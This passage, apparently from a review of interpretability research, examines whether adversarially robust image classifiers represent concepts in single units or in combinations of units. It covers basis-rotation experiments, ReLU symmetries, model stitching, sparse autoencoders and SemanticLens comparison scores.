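Khan and colleagues' robust ResNet-18 still recognises most CIFAR10 images with a single "dog" unit, so dropped features cannot be the whole explanation for that network. If units in the robust AlexNet really do detect fewer concepts each, that is evidence against units having become more mixed. The explanation that best fits the evidence so far is that robust networks build objects from simple units, possibly while also dropping some features. This also fits the human study, in which people understood robust and standard units about equally well from photographs. But these findings come from different networks, and the count of concepts per unit is the weakest of them.

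### Rotating the units

Rotating a layer's axes can show whether concepts line up with single units or with combinations of them. Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, replacing its 256 units with 256 random combinations of them. The rotation lost no information, but it reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell steadily as the angle increased. In this network, single units match human concepts far better than arbitrary combinations do.

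This does not hold for every network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the share of interpretable units, as in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no ReLU at that point, rotation increased the share. Before rotation, both networks without that ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

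The explanation is that ReLU makes a layer's units different from other possible axes. Swapping two units, or doubling one unit's activation, has the same result before or after the ReLU, but most rotations do not. For example, if two units have values of 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, and a 45-degree rotation then gives about 0.71 and 0.71. Rotating before the ReLU gives about 1.41 and 0 instead. Godfrey and colleagues prove that reordering units and multiplying them by positive numbers are the only invertible linear changes that have the same result before or after ReLU. This favors lining features up with the units during training. Without the ReLU, any set of axes would work equally well for the network.

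A robust ResNet-50 has the same ReLUs as a standard one, so its units should also align with concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Adversarial training could still weaken this alignment. If it spread concepts across mixed units, rotating the basis would remove a smaller share of the robust network's detectors than of the standard network's. If it only removed features, the robust network would start with fewer object detectors and lose a similar share of them to rotation.

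Neither Bau and colleagues nor Godfrey and colleagues describe testing an adversarially trained network. Random rotation is also an insensitive way to look for missing dog detectors, since few random combinations of several hundred units will pick out dogs. A more sensitive test would search for the combination that best matches "dog" in each network and compare its IoU with that of the best single unit. If the gap were large in the robust network and small in the standard one, the concept would have moved from single units into combinations. Researchers would then need to check what each unit in the combination responds to by itself to tell mixed units from simple ones.

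Another experiment by Godfrey and colleagues could serve the same purpose. They joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another that differed only in its random start. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale the units, accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one of the layers tested. When it could form any linear combination of units, accuracy barely fell. Most of what the two networks represent therefore corresponds unit by unit, and the rest only through combinations of units. Joining a standard network to a robust one in both ways would show whether adversarial training widens the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of connecting layer.

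### What has been measured on robust networks

Sparse autoencoders have been applied to robust networks, but only to measure how well they reconstruct a layer or how evenly the layer uses its features. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Bereska and colleagues report what the individual features detect, or whether each belongs to one unit or to many. The results are therefore evidence about superposition, and only indirectly about polysemanticity.

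*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* offers a more direct way to test this, with scores for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. The method collects the images that activate a unit most, crops each to the part relevant to the unit, and converts the crops into vectors with CLIP or a similar model. About 30 crops are enough for a stable average on ImageNet. The method also works on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The paper's comparison of label categories, described earlier, covers standard networks. Like CLIP-Dissect, the method uses only a unit's strongest responses, so it could miss a second concept.

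SemanticLens also has a formula for comparing two networks that could help to separate dropped features from replaced ones. Each unit in network *A* is paired with the most similar unit in network *B*, and the similarities are averaged:

$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b)$$

The score depends on the direction of the comparison. If adversarial training only drops features, nearly every robust unit should have a close counterpart in the standard network, but many standard units should have none in the robust one. If it also creates new kinds of unit, both scores should be lower than those for two standard networks trained from different random starts.

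Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder on both a standard and a robust network, so that the two share a dictionary of features. Researchers could then see which features the networks have in common, which the robust one lacks and which it has added. They could also count the units that carry each shared feature to find out whether "dog" has disappeared from the robust network or only from its single units.
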